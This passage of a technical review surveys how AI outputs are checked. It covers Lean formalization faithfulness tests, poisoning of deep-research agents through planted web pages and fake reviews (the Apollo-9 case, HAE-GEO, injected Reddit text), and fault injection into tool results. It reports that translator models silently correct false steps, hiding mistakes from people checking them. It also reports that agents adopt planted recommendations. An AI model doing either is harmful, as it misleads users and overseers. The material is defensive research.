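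The definition has a logical problem, though. If Lean can prove a probe, it can also prove that any statement implies that probe. The faithful and swapped versions of the maximum theorem are both provable, so each implies the other, and they have the same provable consequences. With correct labels and unlimited time, the method could not tell them apart. If it separates such pairs in practice, that must be because 30 seconds is too short to find some implications, or because the labels reflect relevance instead of strict implication. False candidates are easier to distinguish from the original, because a false statement implies everything, including probes that the original doesn't imply.

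The method can accept a false statement, as one of the paper's examples shows. The original theorem was that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same element. The candidate replaced groups with monoids, which don't need inverses, and the method accepted it. The monoid version is false, although Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a difference of convention. The map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1.

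Models write, label and translate the probes, and any of these steps can introduce an error that Lean won't catch. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend using the score to decide which statements experts should read first, not to replace expert review.

### Giving a translator false statements

FaithformBench tests the translator instead of a single translation. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked correct, and had GPT-5.2 change each step to make it false. The translator under test then translated both versions into Lean. A prover model tried to prove each Lean statement and its negation, and Lean checked the proofs.

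A faithful translation of a reasoning step into Lean preserves whether the step is true. If Lean can refute the translation of a true step, the translator has introduced an error. If Lean can prove the translation of a false step, the translator has silently corrected the step or changed it into something else. In one case, the translator changed the false step 2 × 54 = 118 to 2 × 54 = 108. Such a correction might help someone who wants a provable theorem, but it hides the mistake from someone using Lean to check a model's reasoning.

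All four specialized translators often made false steps provable. Goedel's translator was the best at keeping true steps true, but it was also the most likely to make false steps provable on the three harder of the four problem sets. The four general-purpose models made false steps provable less often, perhaps partly because their prompt told them not to correct mistakes. But they still did it sometimes. When a step wrongly calculated change as the amount paid plus the total cost, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that formula into the hypotheses, which made the step trivial to prove.

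This test also relies on models, but most of their failures make it miss errors. If the prover finds neither a proof nor a refutation, the case counts as undecided. The test can wrongly report an error when GPT-5.2 fails to make a step false. Three models judged that it had succeeded in 97.8% of cases, and in a sample of 219, human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's judgment 95.9% of the time. All three judges were also among the systems tested, but removing every doubtful case changed no system's overall score by more than 0.01.

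A translator can score well without being faithful. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

### What Lean checked in the matrix multiplication proof

In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes roughly n²·²⁵ operations, and no method can achieve a lower power. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) compares the 111-page paper with the short Lean file that states the theorem.

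The file defines a program as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each costing one operation. The program must produce the matrix product as an exact algebraic identity, so an approximation or a method that works only for some matrices doesn't count. The exponent is then

ω = the infimum of all τ for which programs exist that multiply n-by-n matrices in at most C·n^τ operations, for some constant C

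The infimum is the greatest lower bound. The theorem states that ω = 9/4 over every field, meaning any number system with the usual rules of arithmetic, such as the rational or real numbers. A reader who agrees with these definitions doesn't have to follow the proof.

The paper's theorem covers slightly more than the Lean version. It also allows division and gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every matrix size n. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields, but only the written proof supports the bound for each size.

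Others have since checked the axioms, kernel and build. The auditing website Go Check Yourself, in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), rebuilt all 257,771 lines without using OpenAI's build scripts. Two kernels, one in C++ and one in Rust, accepted the result, which used only the three standard axioms and no "sorry".

The audit also filled a gap between the Lean proof and the paper. The paper implies a new lower bound on the size of circuits that test whether all items in a list are different, but OpenAI had formalized that bound only for a special kind of network. The auditors proved in Lean that a circuit with n inputs and s gates converts into such a network with at most n + 3s + 2 nodes. They also constructed a working circuit for every word length, because the lower bound would be vacuous if no such circuit existed.

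Human mathematicians contributed in other ways. Maier reports that Rafael Pass found an independent proof of the upper bound, ω ≤ 9/4, and that other researchers extended it to every field. One group also showed that this type of argument can't give a bound below 9/4. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) explains the upper bound and writes out an algorithm.

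A Lean proof doesn't confirm the written argument published alongside it. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* that Lean accepts any valid proof of a statement, whatever route it takes. Euclid proved by contradiction that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides, but a Lean proof can reflect the triangle instead and never test Euclid's reasoning. When Mao and colleagues made Lean follow the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* sentence by sentence, they found at least 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the translation. The matrix multiplication paper also differs from its Lean version, which proves one theorem without the companion papers that the paper cites for it.

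Unformalized proofs lack the protection of a computer check. OpenAI withdrew three of its algebraic geometry papers in October after a sign error was found, and none of the three had a Lean proof. Many of the results it released that month had one, including the proof of the unique games conjecture, a central problem about the difficulty of approximation. But Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the day after the release, that hardly anyone yet understood any of the proofs.

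People came to understand the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem much faster. The theorem states that any polynomial of limited degree that takes values between 0 and 1 on strings of bits, and varies enough, must have at least one bit with substantial influence on its value. This limits how much quantum computers can speed up answering yes-or-no questions on most inputs. A human attempt at a proof in 2019 turned out to be wrong (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). The AI proof of November 2026 has a Lean certificate, and Blanc, Docter and colleagues worked through the argument with help from Anthropic's public models. Their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), organizes the argument into four main steps, connects each to earlier mathematics, and accepts weaker numerical bounds than the original's to make the ideas easier to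 follow.

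## Errors and planted falsehoods in retrieved sources

Unlike a proof checker, a search engine can work as designed and still return a page that is outdated, mistaken or planted. As the revenue example showed, such errors are hard to see in a trace.

### The five steps of a search

| Step | What happens | What the user relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model turns the question into search terms | The terms match the wording of the relevant pages |
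| Index | The search engine looks through its stored copy of the web | The copy contains the right page in its current version |
| Ranking | The search engine puts the matching pages in order | The top results are reliable as well as relevant |
| Selection | The model chooses which results to open | A title and a short extract are enough to choose well |
| Reading | The runtime fetches a page and passes text to the model | The text includes the part that matters |

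The model controls only the query and which results it selects. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the risks for deep-research agents, which search many times and then write a cited report. It points out that outside companies decide the ranking and that anyone can publish a page. Later queries also depend on what the agent has already read, so one misleading page found early can steer the rest of the search.

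*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that chatbots tend to cite popular sites, but a page on a popular site can still be false.

The model may also read much less of a page than its citation suggests. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies three open-source agents. Reddit blocks their ordinary requests, so by default they see only the search engine's extract of a thread, about 25 words. When full pages are available, one agent, STORM, joins their text and cuts the result off at 4,000 words. An agent could easily miss a correction near the end of a long thread.

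A website can show an agent a different page from the one it shows people, so a person who follows the citation sees nothing wrong. None of the 34 studies in Luo and colleagues' survey examined this trick.

### Honest failures

Many source errors involve no deception. A search engine takes time to register changes to a page, and it may drop older pages altogether. Other old pages stay in the index long after they stop being relevant. Zhang and colleagues recall that Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after the search retrieved an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. In the revenue example, the wrong price rise of 15% might be the correct figure for an earlier year.

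A search can also find nothing even though the fact exists. This failure produces no false statement to catch, so measuring it requires a collection of documents whose contents are known.

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model running on a laptop write cited reports on 63 research questions, each based on the title and abstract of a recent paper. The works cited in that paper counted as the right sources. All of them were in the collection of 1,062 documents, so if one was missing from a report, either the search or the model had missed it.

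Chaganti separates support from coverage:

support rate = supported claims / cited claims

share of right papers cited = share found by the search × share of those that the model cited

coverage = support rate × share of right papers cited

The search found only 43.2% of the right papers. The model cited about 92% of those, so it cited about 40% of the right papers overall. Its support rate was 0.58 and its coverage was 0.22. (Multiplying the two averages gives 0.23, but Chaganti calculated coverage for each question and then averaged.)

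Giving the model the right papers directly raised coverage to 0.33 but left the support rate at 0.58, so the support rate did not reflect how much the search had missed. Showing the model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 raised the support rate from 0.45 to 0.58, but the share of right papers cited stayed near 40%.

The low scores apply to one very small model, and a paper that the original authors didn't cite might have served just as well. But the distinction matters for any agent. Someone could confirm every citation in a report and still not know that the most important source was missing. When a search finds nothing, the agent can say it found no evidence, but not that none exists.

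### Planted pages

Poisoning means planting false material where a model is likely to retrieve it. PoisonedRAG, an early study, showed that adding a few malicious texts to a document collection could make a model give an answer the attacker chose. The attack works only if the system retrieves a planted text and the model then bases its answer on it.

Luo and colleagues explain why results like this don't carry over directly to agents that search the web. The earlier attacks usually assumed that the attacker knew the question, had access to the retrieval system and faced a single search. A web agent writes its own queries and searches repeatedly. The repeated searches may dilute a false page's influence by returning legitimate pages too, but they can also amplify it if the agent starts searching for the false page's claims.

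Planted text can mislead an agent by stating something false, even if it contains no hidden commands, because the agent's job is to draw conclusions from what it reads.

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, demonstrated this in March 2026 on its annual consumer-rights program. An industry insider invented a fitness wristband called the Apollo-9, with features such as "quantum entanglement sensing", and used commercial software to spread fake reviews of it. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), a popular chatbot was recommending the wristband within hours, and several platforms were recommending it three days later. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports just over ten fake articles. Similar services are sold openly in China, at 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months.

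Cheng (2026) also reported the case for China Daily in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*. All three accounts rely on CCTV's broadcast, so they count as one source for what the chatbots said. Chatbots now correctly call the Apollo-9 a fake. The blogger aritang attributes this to the news coverage, which has replaced the fake reviews as the main material on the subject. The blogger also reports that the same poisoning method worked with another invented product the day after the broadcast.

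A single false page can be enough to mislead a model. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a web article ranking tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Google's Gemini app repeated the ranking within 24 hours. Despite the title, that speed suggests the app found the article through search rather than learning it in training. In this case and CCTV's, the subject was invented, so no accurate pages about it competed with the false ones.

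### False additions to pages that agents already use

Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when honest pages compete in search results. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Pages on sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit and YouTube, made up 17% to 23% of the results, and the same few pages kept coming up. One YouTube video appeared for 11 questions comparing products.

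They then simulated a false addition to one such page per topic. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or service, so nothing false went onto the live web.

| Share of runs (%) | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returned the altered page | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
| The report cited the altered page | 60.6 | 55.2 | 34.4 |
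| The report mentioned the invented product | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
| The report mentioned it, counting only runs that returned the page | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |

A false recommendation gets into the report only if the search returns the page containing it and the model then uses it, so the overall rate is the product of the rates for these two steps. For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307.

The paper's abstract mislabels 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the false text. Those numbers are the rates of mention among runs that returned the page, and the overall citation rates are 34% to 61%. Luo and colleagues' survey repeats the mislabeled figure, so its agreement with the paper adds no evidence.

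False text can affect an agent's report even when it is a small share of what the agent reads. In another test, Zhang and colleagues added a longer passage to full Reddit threads. The passage made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of all the retrieved text, but when the search returned an altered thread, 30% to 53% of the reports mentioned the invented product.

The topic made a large difference. When the search returned the altered page, an invented roadside-assistance service got into 45% to 100% of the reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency got into only 0% to 30%. After moderators of forums about medical supplements said they were seeing such attacks, Zhang and colleagues tested 460 questions based on forum posts. An invented compound appeared in 46 of the reports.

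All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and stronger models may be harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test commercial agents without publishing false pages, but they found that 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations were to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's agent.

### HAE-GEO: making the same lie look better supported

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested newer models and varied how convincing the false evidence looked. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, has 72,039 ordinary web pages about consumer products, from sunscreen to power banks. To these they added 770 false pages promoting 154 invented brands, five pages per brand. They wrote three versions of the false set:

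- Level 1 asserts the claim directly, typically in a personal or community post.
- Level 2 places the same claim in a plausible buying guide, ranking or review.
- Level 3 adds ratings, certifications, test reports and customer feedback, spread over several pages that appear to confirm one another.

The brands, the claims and the number of false pages are the same at every level, so the levels differ only in presentation. False pages make up about 1% of the collection, and none contains instructions to the agent.

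Ten agents answered 120 questions in Chinese. Half of the questions asked for a comparison or recommendation, and the other half asked the agent to verify something. The search tool returned only titles, addresses and dates, so an agent had to open a page to read it. Each agent worked once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that warned about fake brands and disguised advertising and told the agent to check unfamiliar brands against official and independent sources.

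For each run i, let Eᵢ = 1 if the agent saw a relevant invented brand on a false page, and let Yᵢ = 1 if its final answer recommended that brand. Otherwise each is 0. Even "worth considering" counts as a recommendation. The fooled rate is

FR = Σ EᵢYᵢ / Σ Eᵢ

The fooled rate includes only runs in which the agent saw the brand. If the agent saw it in 60 of 120 runs and recommended it in 18 of those, the rate is 30%, not 15%.

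Bi and colleagues counted a run as independently verified only if the agent searched specifically to check the brand and then opened a new page that wasn't one of the planted ones. With the cautionary prompt, the ten agents together had these results:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.2% |
| Fooled rate | 28.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| Recovery, among runs that first accepted the brand and then verified it | 9 of 11 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 |

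The cautionary prompt helped. With the ordinary prompt, agents verified the brand in only about 2% of runs, and their average fooled rate rose from 43% at level 1 to 51% at level 3. But even with the warning, better-looking evidence fooled more agents. The warned agents checked equally often at every level, so a drop in checking can't explain the rise.

Bi and colleagues conclude that verification rarely leads to recovery. The recovery rates are based on too few runs to show whether verification becomes less effective at higher levels. At level 3, one different outcome would change the rate from 67% to 33% or 100%. With the ordinary prompt, only two runs per level qualified. GPT-5.6 Sol contributed none, because its traces contained no text before the final answer that could show whether it had accepted a brand.

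The bigger problem is that the agents rarely verified anything. Even with an explicit warning, about five runs in six obtained no independent evidence. At level 1, 71.4% of runs avoided recommending the brand. Even if every run that obtained such evidence was among them, at least 54% of all runs avoided the brand without it. Those agents probably judged the pages by their appearance, which levels 2 and 3 improve.

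An invented brand is also hard to check because genuine pages presumably don't mention it, so the agent has to treat an empty search as a warning. But Chaganti's agent failed to find most of the right papers even though they all existed, and a legitimate new company might leave just as few traces. So an agent that distrusts every brand it can't confirm will reject some real ones.

The prompt's effect varied widely between agents. At level 3, it lowered the fooled rate from 35.9% to 18.8% for Kimi-K3 and from 51.6% to 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, but only from 46.8% to 42.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the ten agents did slightly better at level 3 than at level 1. Only 64 of the 120 questions involved an invented brand, so one answer changes an agent's rate by more than 1.5 points.

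Bi and colleagues tested two other changes, each on the same two models. Turning on written reasoning lowered the fooled rate in every comparison, in one case from 43.3% to 23.5%. Letting the agent keep searching, instead of answering from a single search, also made it recommend fewer invented brands.

The cautionary prompt added an average of 1.8 tool calls per question and increased the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) by about 25%. GPT-5.5 rated all ten agents' answers less useful with the prompt, by 0.01 to 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 2.

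### Filtering sources and text

A simpler defense is to ignore sites where anyone can post, which assumes that someone can list the risky sources in advance. Zhang and colleagues tried it on Co-STORM by blocking eight sites. The agent didn't search more to compensate, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The abstract says that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports", which sounds worse than the measured loss. But the score depends mostly on how well the model writes, so it could fail to reflect the value of firsthand experience that people share only on forums. Blocking also does nothing about false pages on other sites, such as the official-looking ones in level 3 of HAE-GEO.

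Anomaly detection relies on planted text looking unusual. Zhang and colleagues tried three detectors that measure how improbable a text is according to a language model. The detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planted text was also more fluent than real forum posts, so a filter that removed the most unusual text would tend to keep the false recommendation and delete the honest comments.

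They also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. A manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another. But two reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, so a fairer baseline would be the similarity between two clean reports on the same question.

Luo and colleagues tested four defenses against a less direct form of poisoning. In a small simulated web, the attacker's pages introduced an invented measure of quality and reported that the attacker's product scored well on it, without ever calling the product the best. Agents ranked the product first in 16% of runs when there were many honest pages about the category, and in 28% when there were few. Pages that only praised the product succeeded in 0% and 6% of runs, respectively.

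The next table shows how the defenses performed with two of the three models, over 160 runs per figure.

| Defense | Attacker's product ranked first, under attack (%) | Best product ranked first, without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 100 |
| Remove pages that contain commands to an AI | 20.0 | 100 |
| Drop follow-up searches that stray from the question | 20.0 | 100 |
| Tell the agent to cross-check its sources | 8.8 | 86.2 |
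| Mark evidence that depends on an idea from one site | 15.0 | 100 |

The filter for commands found nothing because the pages contained no commands. Dropping searches unrelated to the question failed partly because a search for the invented measure looked relevant.

Telling the agent to cross-check reduced the attack's success the most, but largely because the agent more often refused to choose. With this instruction, it named no winner in 12.5% of runs even when there was no attack. Under attack, it chose the best product less often with the instruction than without it (66.2% against 73.1%). Marking ideas that came from a single site avoided these problems, but when the attacker used a second site, it lowered the attack's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%.

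The agent in these tests was simple, the models ran with their reasoning mode off, and the simulated web had only 360 honest pages. The exact rates may therefore differ elsewhere, but the reasons for the failures probably still apply.

### Answering from separate documents

Another approach is to keep a false page from influencing how the model reads the accurate ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers.

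A majority vote shows why this can work. If there are m groups and k false passages, each in only one group, then at least m − k groups contain no false passages. If all of those groups give the right answer and k is less than m/2, the right answer wins. RobustRAG combines keywords or next-token predictions instead of counting votes, but its guarantee also requires that few passages be false.

The assumption that honest pages are in the majority can fail on the open web. HAE-GEO has five false pages for each invented brand, and a search returns ten results. If all five appear and each page forms its own group, the honest pages no longer have a majority. For a product like the Apollo-9, there may be no honest pages.

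The method also makes some questions harder to answer. If one page names a company's founder and another gives the founder's birthplace, a model that reads the pages separately can't say where the company's founder was born. Luo and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only a single round of retrieval, whereas a research agent uses what it finds in one round to decide what to search for in the next.

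Having several agents vote doesn't help if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed accepted a rumor more than half the time, both under a majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

### Tracing claims to independent origins

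Voting and cross-checking both work better when the sources are independent, but the number of websites is a poor measure of independence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) sets out a better test, which is to trace each source's evidence for the claim to its origin. Two news sites that print the same press release share an origin and count once, as do several channels run by the same organization.

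News articles often share an origin. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample was missing many of the matching articles. Most of the copies came from news agencies, outlets with the same owner, or syndication.

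In one experiment, language models read false claims about invented people and were asked whether the claims were true. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. When it was told that all three reports came from one story, it still accepted 82%, which was not a significant drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims after three identical reports, but none when it was told that they came from one story.

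Removing copies of a report before the model sees them works better for small models. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed the model only one report from each group of copies. phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the claims without this step. With it, phi4 accepted 9% of those spread by direct copying and 14% of those spread by rewritten articles, but still accepted 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details.

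Copies of true stories are removed too, so the models' acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

The method depends on recognizing copies. Comparing the text caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles rewritten by a language model. A second test, which checks whether an article contains names missing from the earlier one, caught most of the rewrites. But it recognized only 17% of the real articles that shared a source without being close copies.

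Sometimes the agent can see that its sources share an origin and still ignore it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models sets of five pages that repeated a claim from one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5%.

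Those five models accepted 79% to 100% of matching claims that had independent evidence, so they were not simply rejecting everything. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest rate, turned down about a fifth of the well-supported claims.

Some of the good results depended on the weak source sounding unreliable. When every page used the same neutral style and only the citations showed that the pages shared an origin, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku treated most of the claims as established. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus clearly distinguished claims with one origin from claims with two.

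A correct judgment can also get lost between steps. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the sources, it correctly judged 97 of 100 cases where a claim had a weak origin. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict to the summary cut that to 3. Giving a model the map of citations helped much less than giving it the conclusion. The model most prone to this error still made it in 22 of 30 cases when given the map, but never when given the conclusion.

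In these tests, the pages cited one another and the original source was among them, a trail that a careful attacker would not leave. Metales and colleagues found no solution for outlets that agree on a false story without copying each other, because their articles look like independent reports. The level 3 pages in HAE-GEO pose the same problem.

In such cases, an agent needs evidence that the attacker can't easily produce. The cautionary prompt in HAE-GEO included an instruction to look up the company behind an unfamiliar brand. An official company register is harder to fake than a set of reviews, but it helps only if the agent's search tool can reach it.

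## Whether models notice a wrong tool result

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of agents that analyze data, covers wrong results other than false pages: out-of-date summaries, bugs in arithmetic or unit conversion, and correct figures with the wrong label, such as one store's sales listed under another's name. Any of these can be a silent error, in which case the model is the first, and often the only, part of the chain that could catch it.

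Researchers use fault injection to find out how often models catch such mistakes. Their software intercepts a tool result on its way to the model and replaces it with a prepared failure. They can then see whether the model notices the fault, whether it changes its plan, and whether it still completes the task. One can happen without another. An agent can recognize a bad value but have no other way to get the right one. It can also repeat a call for an unrelated reason and get the right value without ever having doubted the first.

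### The broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a wrong answer from a calculator. The calculator changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, so 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. People can often spot such errors without doing the whole calculation, for example by noticing that 120 × 131 has to end in zero.

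The models often copied the calculator's wrong number and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy fell as much as 47% below what they achieved without a calculator. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned in writing, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 86% to 89%.

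Models spotted errors more easily than they fixed them. When Sun and colleagues mixed in 300 correct results and asked the models only to accept or reject each one, GPT-4 judged 92% correctly with no warning and GPT-3.5 judged 79%. The warnings made the smaller models reject many correct results too. Models caught errors most easily in problems they could solve alone, and rejected far fewer wrong results when the true answer was above a million.

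These models are long out of date, and an error in a single calculation is easy to find because the model can redo the calculation. An agent in the middle of a long task has to notice the bad value while doing something else, and may be unable to recompute it.

### Explicit and silent failures in longer tasks

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this on 24 tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a trading account and a travel booking service. Six models, all from 2025 or earlier, made 1,920 runs. Each run had either no fault or one of these four:

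- The tool times out.
- The tool disappears, and the agent gets a message that it is unavailable.
- The tool rejects the call because one of its parameters has a new name.
- The call succeeds but returns a wrong value. For example, a number is off by 20% to 60%, or a list is missing an item.

The first three faults produce an error message, and the fourth does not. Each fault occurred only once, so a later call could succeed. Kraishan analyzed 1,694 runs and excluded the other 226, in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent never called the tool that was due to fail.

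Kraishan used a language model to judge whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem, based on the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next. The judging model was not told whether there was a fault. Its judgments matched Kraishan's in 85.9% of the 92 runs that both labeled.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem (%) | Final state matched a fault-free run (%) | Extra steps |
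|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6 | 59.6 | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2 | 39.9 | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2 | 59.2 | 1.9 |
| Silent wrong value | 58.8 | 60.4 | 0.6 |

Overall, agents reacted to 91.3% of explicit errors and 58.8% of silent ones. The three types of explicit error call for different responses (retrying, finding another tool, rewriting the call), but agents noticed them at almost the same rate. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of the result.

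The 58.8% overstates how many agents caught the wrong value, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked normally. If false alarms are equally common when a value is wrong, the share d of agents that really noticed satisfies

d + (1 − d) × 0.268 = 0.588, which gives d ≈ 0.44.

The same correction lowers the figure for explicit errors only to 88%.

However, some of the wrong values may have been impossible to notice. An agent that knows a tank's capacity can notice a fuel reading above it, but it may have seen nothing that contradicts a share price that is 30% too high. The 58.8% includes both kinds of error, so it doesn't measure only the agent's carelessness.

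Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the simulated environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Because models sample their outputs at random, even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The measure also misses wrong statements to the user. If an agent reports the wrong account balance, the account doesn't change, so the run can still count as recovered.

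Agents recovered in 55.6% of runs when they noticed the fault and 55.7% when they didn't. This comparison may hide a benefit from noticing, because silent faults were the hardest to notice but among the easiest to recover from. Among faults of the same type, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times higher when the agent noticed. After also adjusting for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant.

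Measuring the stages separately is easy to get wrong. Gurram reported that a model's ability to reject a bad value was unrelated to its ability to recover from one, but later withdrew the claim because the supposed rejection rate had mostly measured whether the agent made a tool call at all.

### Reasoning and reminders to check

Kraishan compared ordinary models with three models from the same family that reason at length before acting. The table covers all four faults and lists the ordinary model first in each pair of figures.

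| Family | Noticed (%) | Changed the next action (%) | Recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.2 → 82.0 | 70.8 → 75.2 | 68.3 → 66.5 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 82.5 → 78.6 | 65.9 → 74.6 | 42.1 → 38.9 |
| Qwen3 | 84.0 → 67.5 | 74.8 → 92.6 | 46.6 → 44.2 |

Across all pairs, the reasoning versions noticed wrong tool results 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The difference in recovery was too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen3 showed the clearest differences. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rule about reasoning models.

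The measure of noticing may also understate how often reasoning models notice faults, because an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. A reasoning model could recognize the problem in its private reasoning and try something else, which would lower its score for noticing and raise its score for changing plan, as in the table. The equal recovery rates don't depend on what the agents wrote, so they are better evidence that reasoning brought no large benefit.

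Kraishan also added an instruction to check after every tool call whether the result was what the agent expected. In the Claude pair, the only models tested this way, the share of silent errors noticed went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

A more detailed warning did help in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks in which an agent can often get around a broken tool by retrying or choosing another. The table shows the share of tasks completed when one tool silently returned a wrong result on its first call and worked normally afterwards. These silent faults include impossible values, such as a negative stock count.

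| Model | No fault (%) | Silent fault (%) | Silent fault, with warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 5.8 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 6.8 | 43.3 |

The warning told the agent that tools might fail and described ways to recover. Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that prompting leaves the problem "unaddressed", which understates a rise from 7% to 43%. But even with the warning, the average recovery rate across nine models was 37 points lower for silent faults than for explicit ones. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary task completion but only 4.9 points in recovery.

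Telling an agent what to do about a wrong result may matter more than warning it that the result is wrong. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) added a separate program that checks each tool result against rules learned from fault-free runs, such as that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the program adds a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. On 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks, this raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. When they removed the list of tools but kept the warning, the gain disappeared.

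Without the notes, the two DeepSeek models in that study completed 27 of 160 runs with extended reasoning and 27 of 160 without it. The agents' standard instructions already told them to inspect unexpected results, so neither that advice nor more reasoning was enough.

The checking program flagged about 80% of silent faults in a test on ToolMaze but only 46% of faults modeled on real incidents. In one set of these runs, it caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values such as numbers and dates, but only 6 of 27 errors inside plausible text.

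### Right answers that leave the error in place

Sometimes an agent recovers from a wrong tool result without mentioning it. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts from successful runs on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. In each run, the researchers replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, then let the run continue with working tools. They made 3,175 such runs with three models and six kinds of false result.

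The agent still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs. In 54.8% of all judged runs, it did so without saying that the earlier evidence was wrong, so nearly two thirds of the correct answers came from traces that contained an uncorrected false result. This doesn't affect anyone who reads only the answer, but someone who reuses an intermediate finding from the trace could repeat the error.

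Silence doesn't prove that the agent failed to notice. It might have found better evidence in a later search, or known the answer from training and never relied on the false result. The experiment also makes recovery fairly easy, since each model had already answered the question correctly once and none of its later tool results were falsified. Even so, Llama-3.3-70B recovered only 71% to 78% of the time, compared with 94% to 98% for GPT-4.1. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but they usually missed false evidence that read well.

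### Models that ignore correct results

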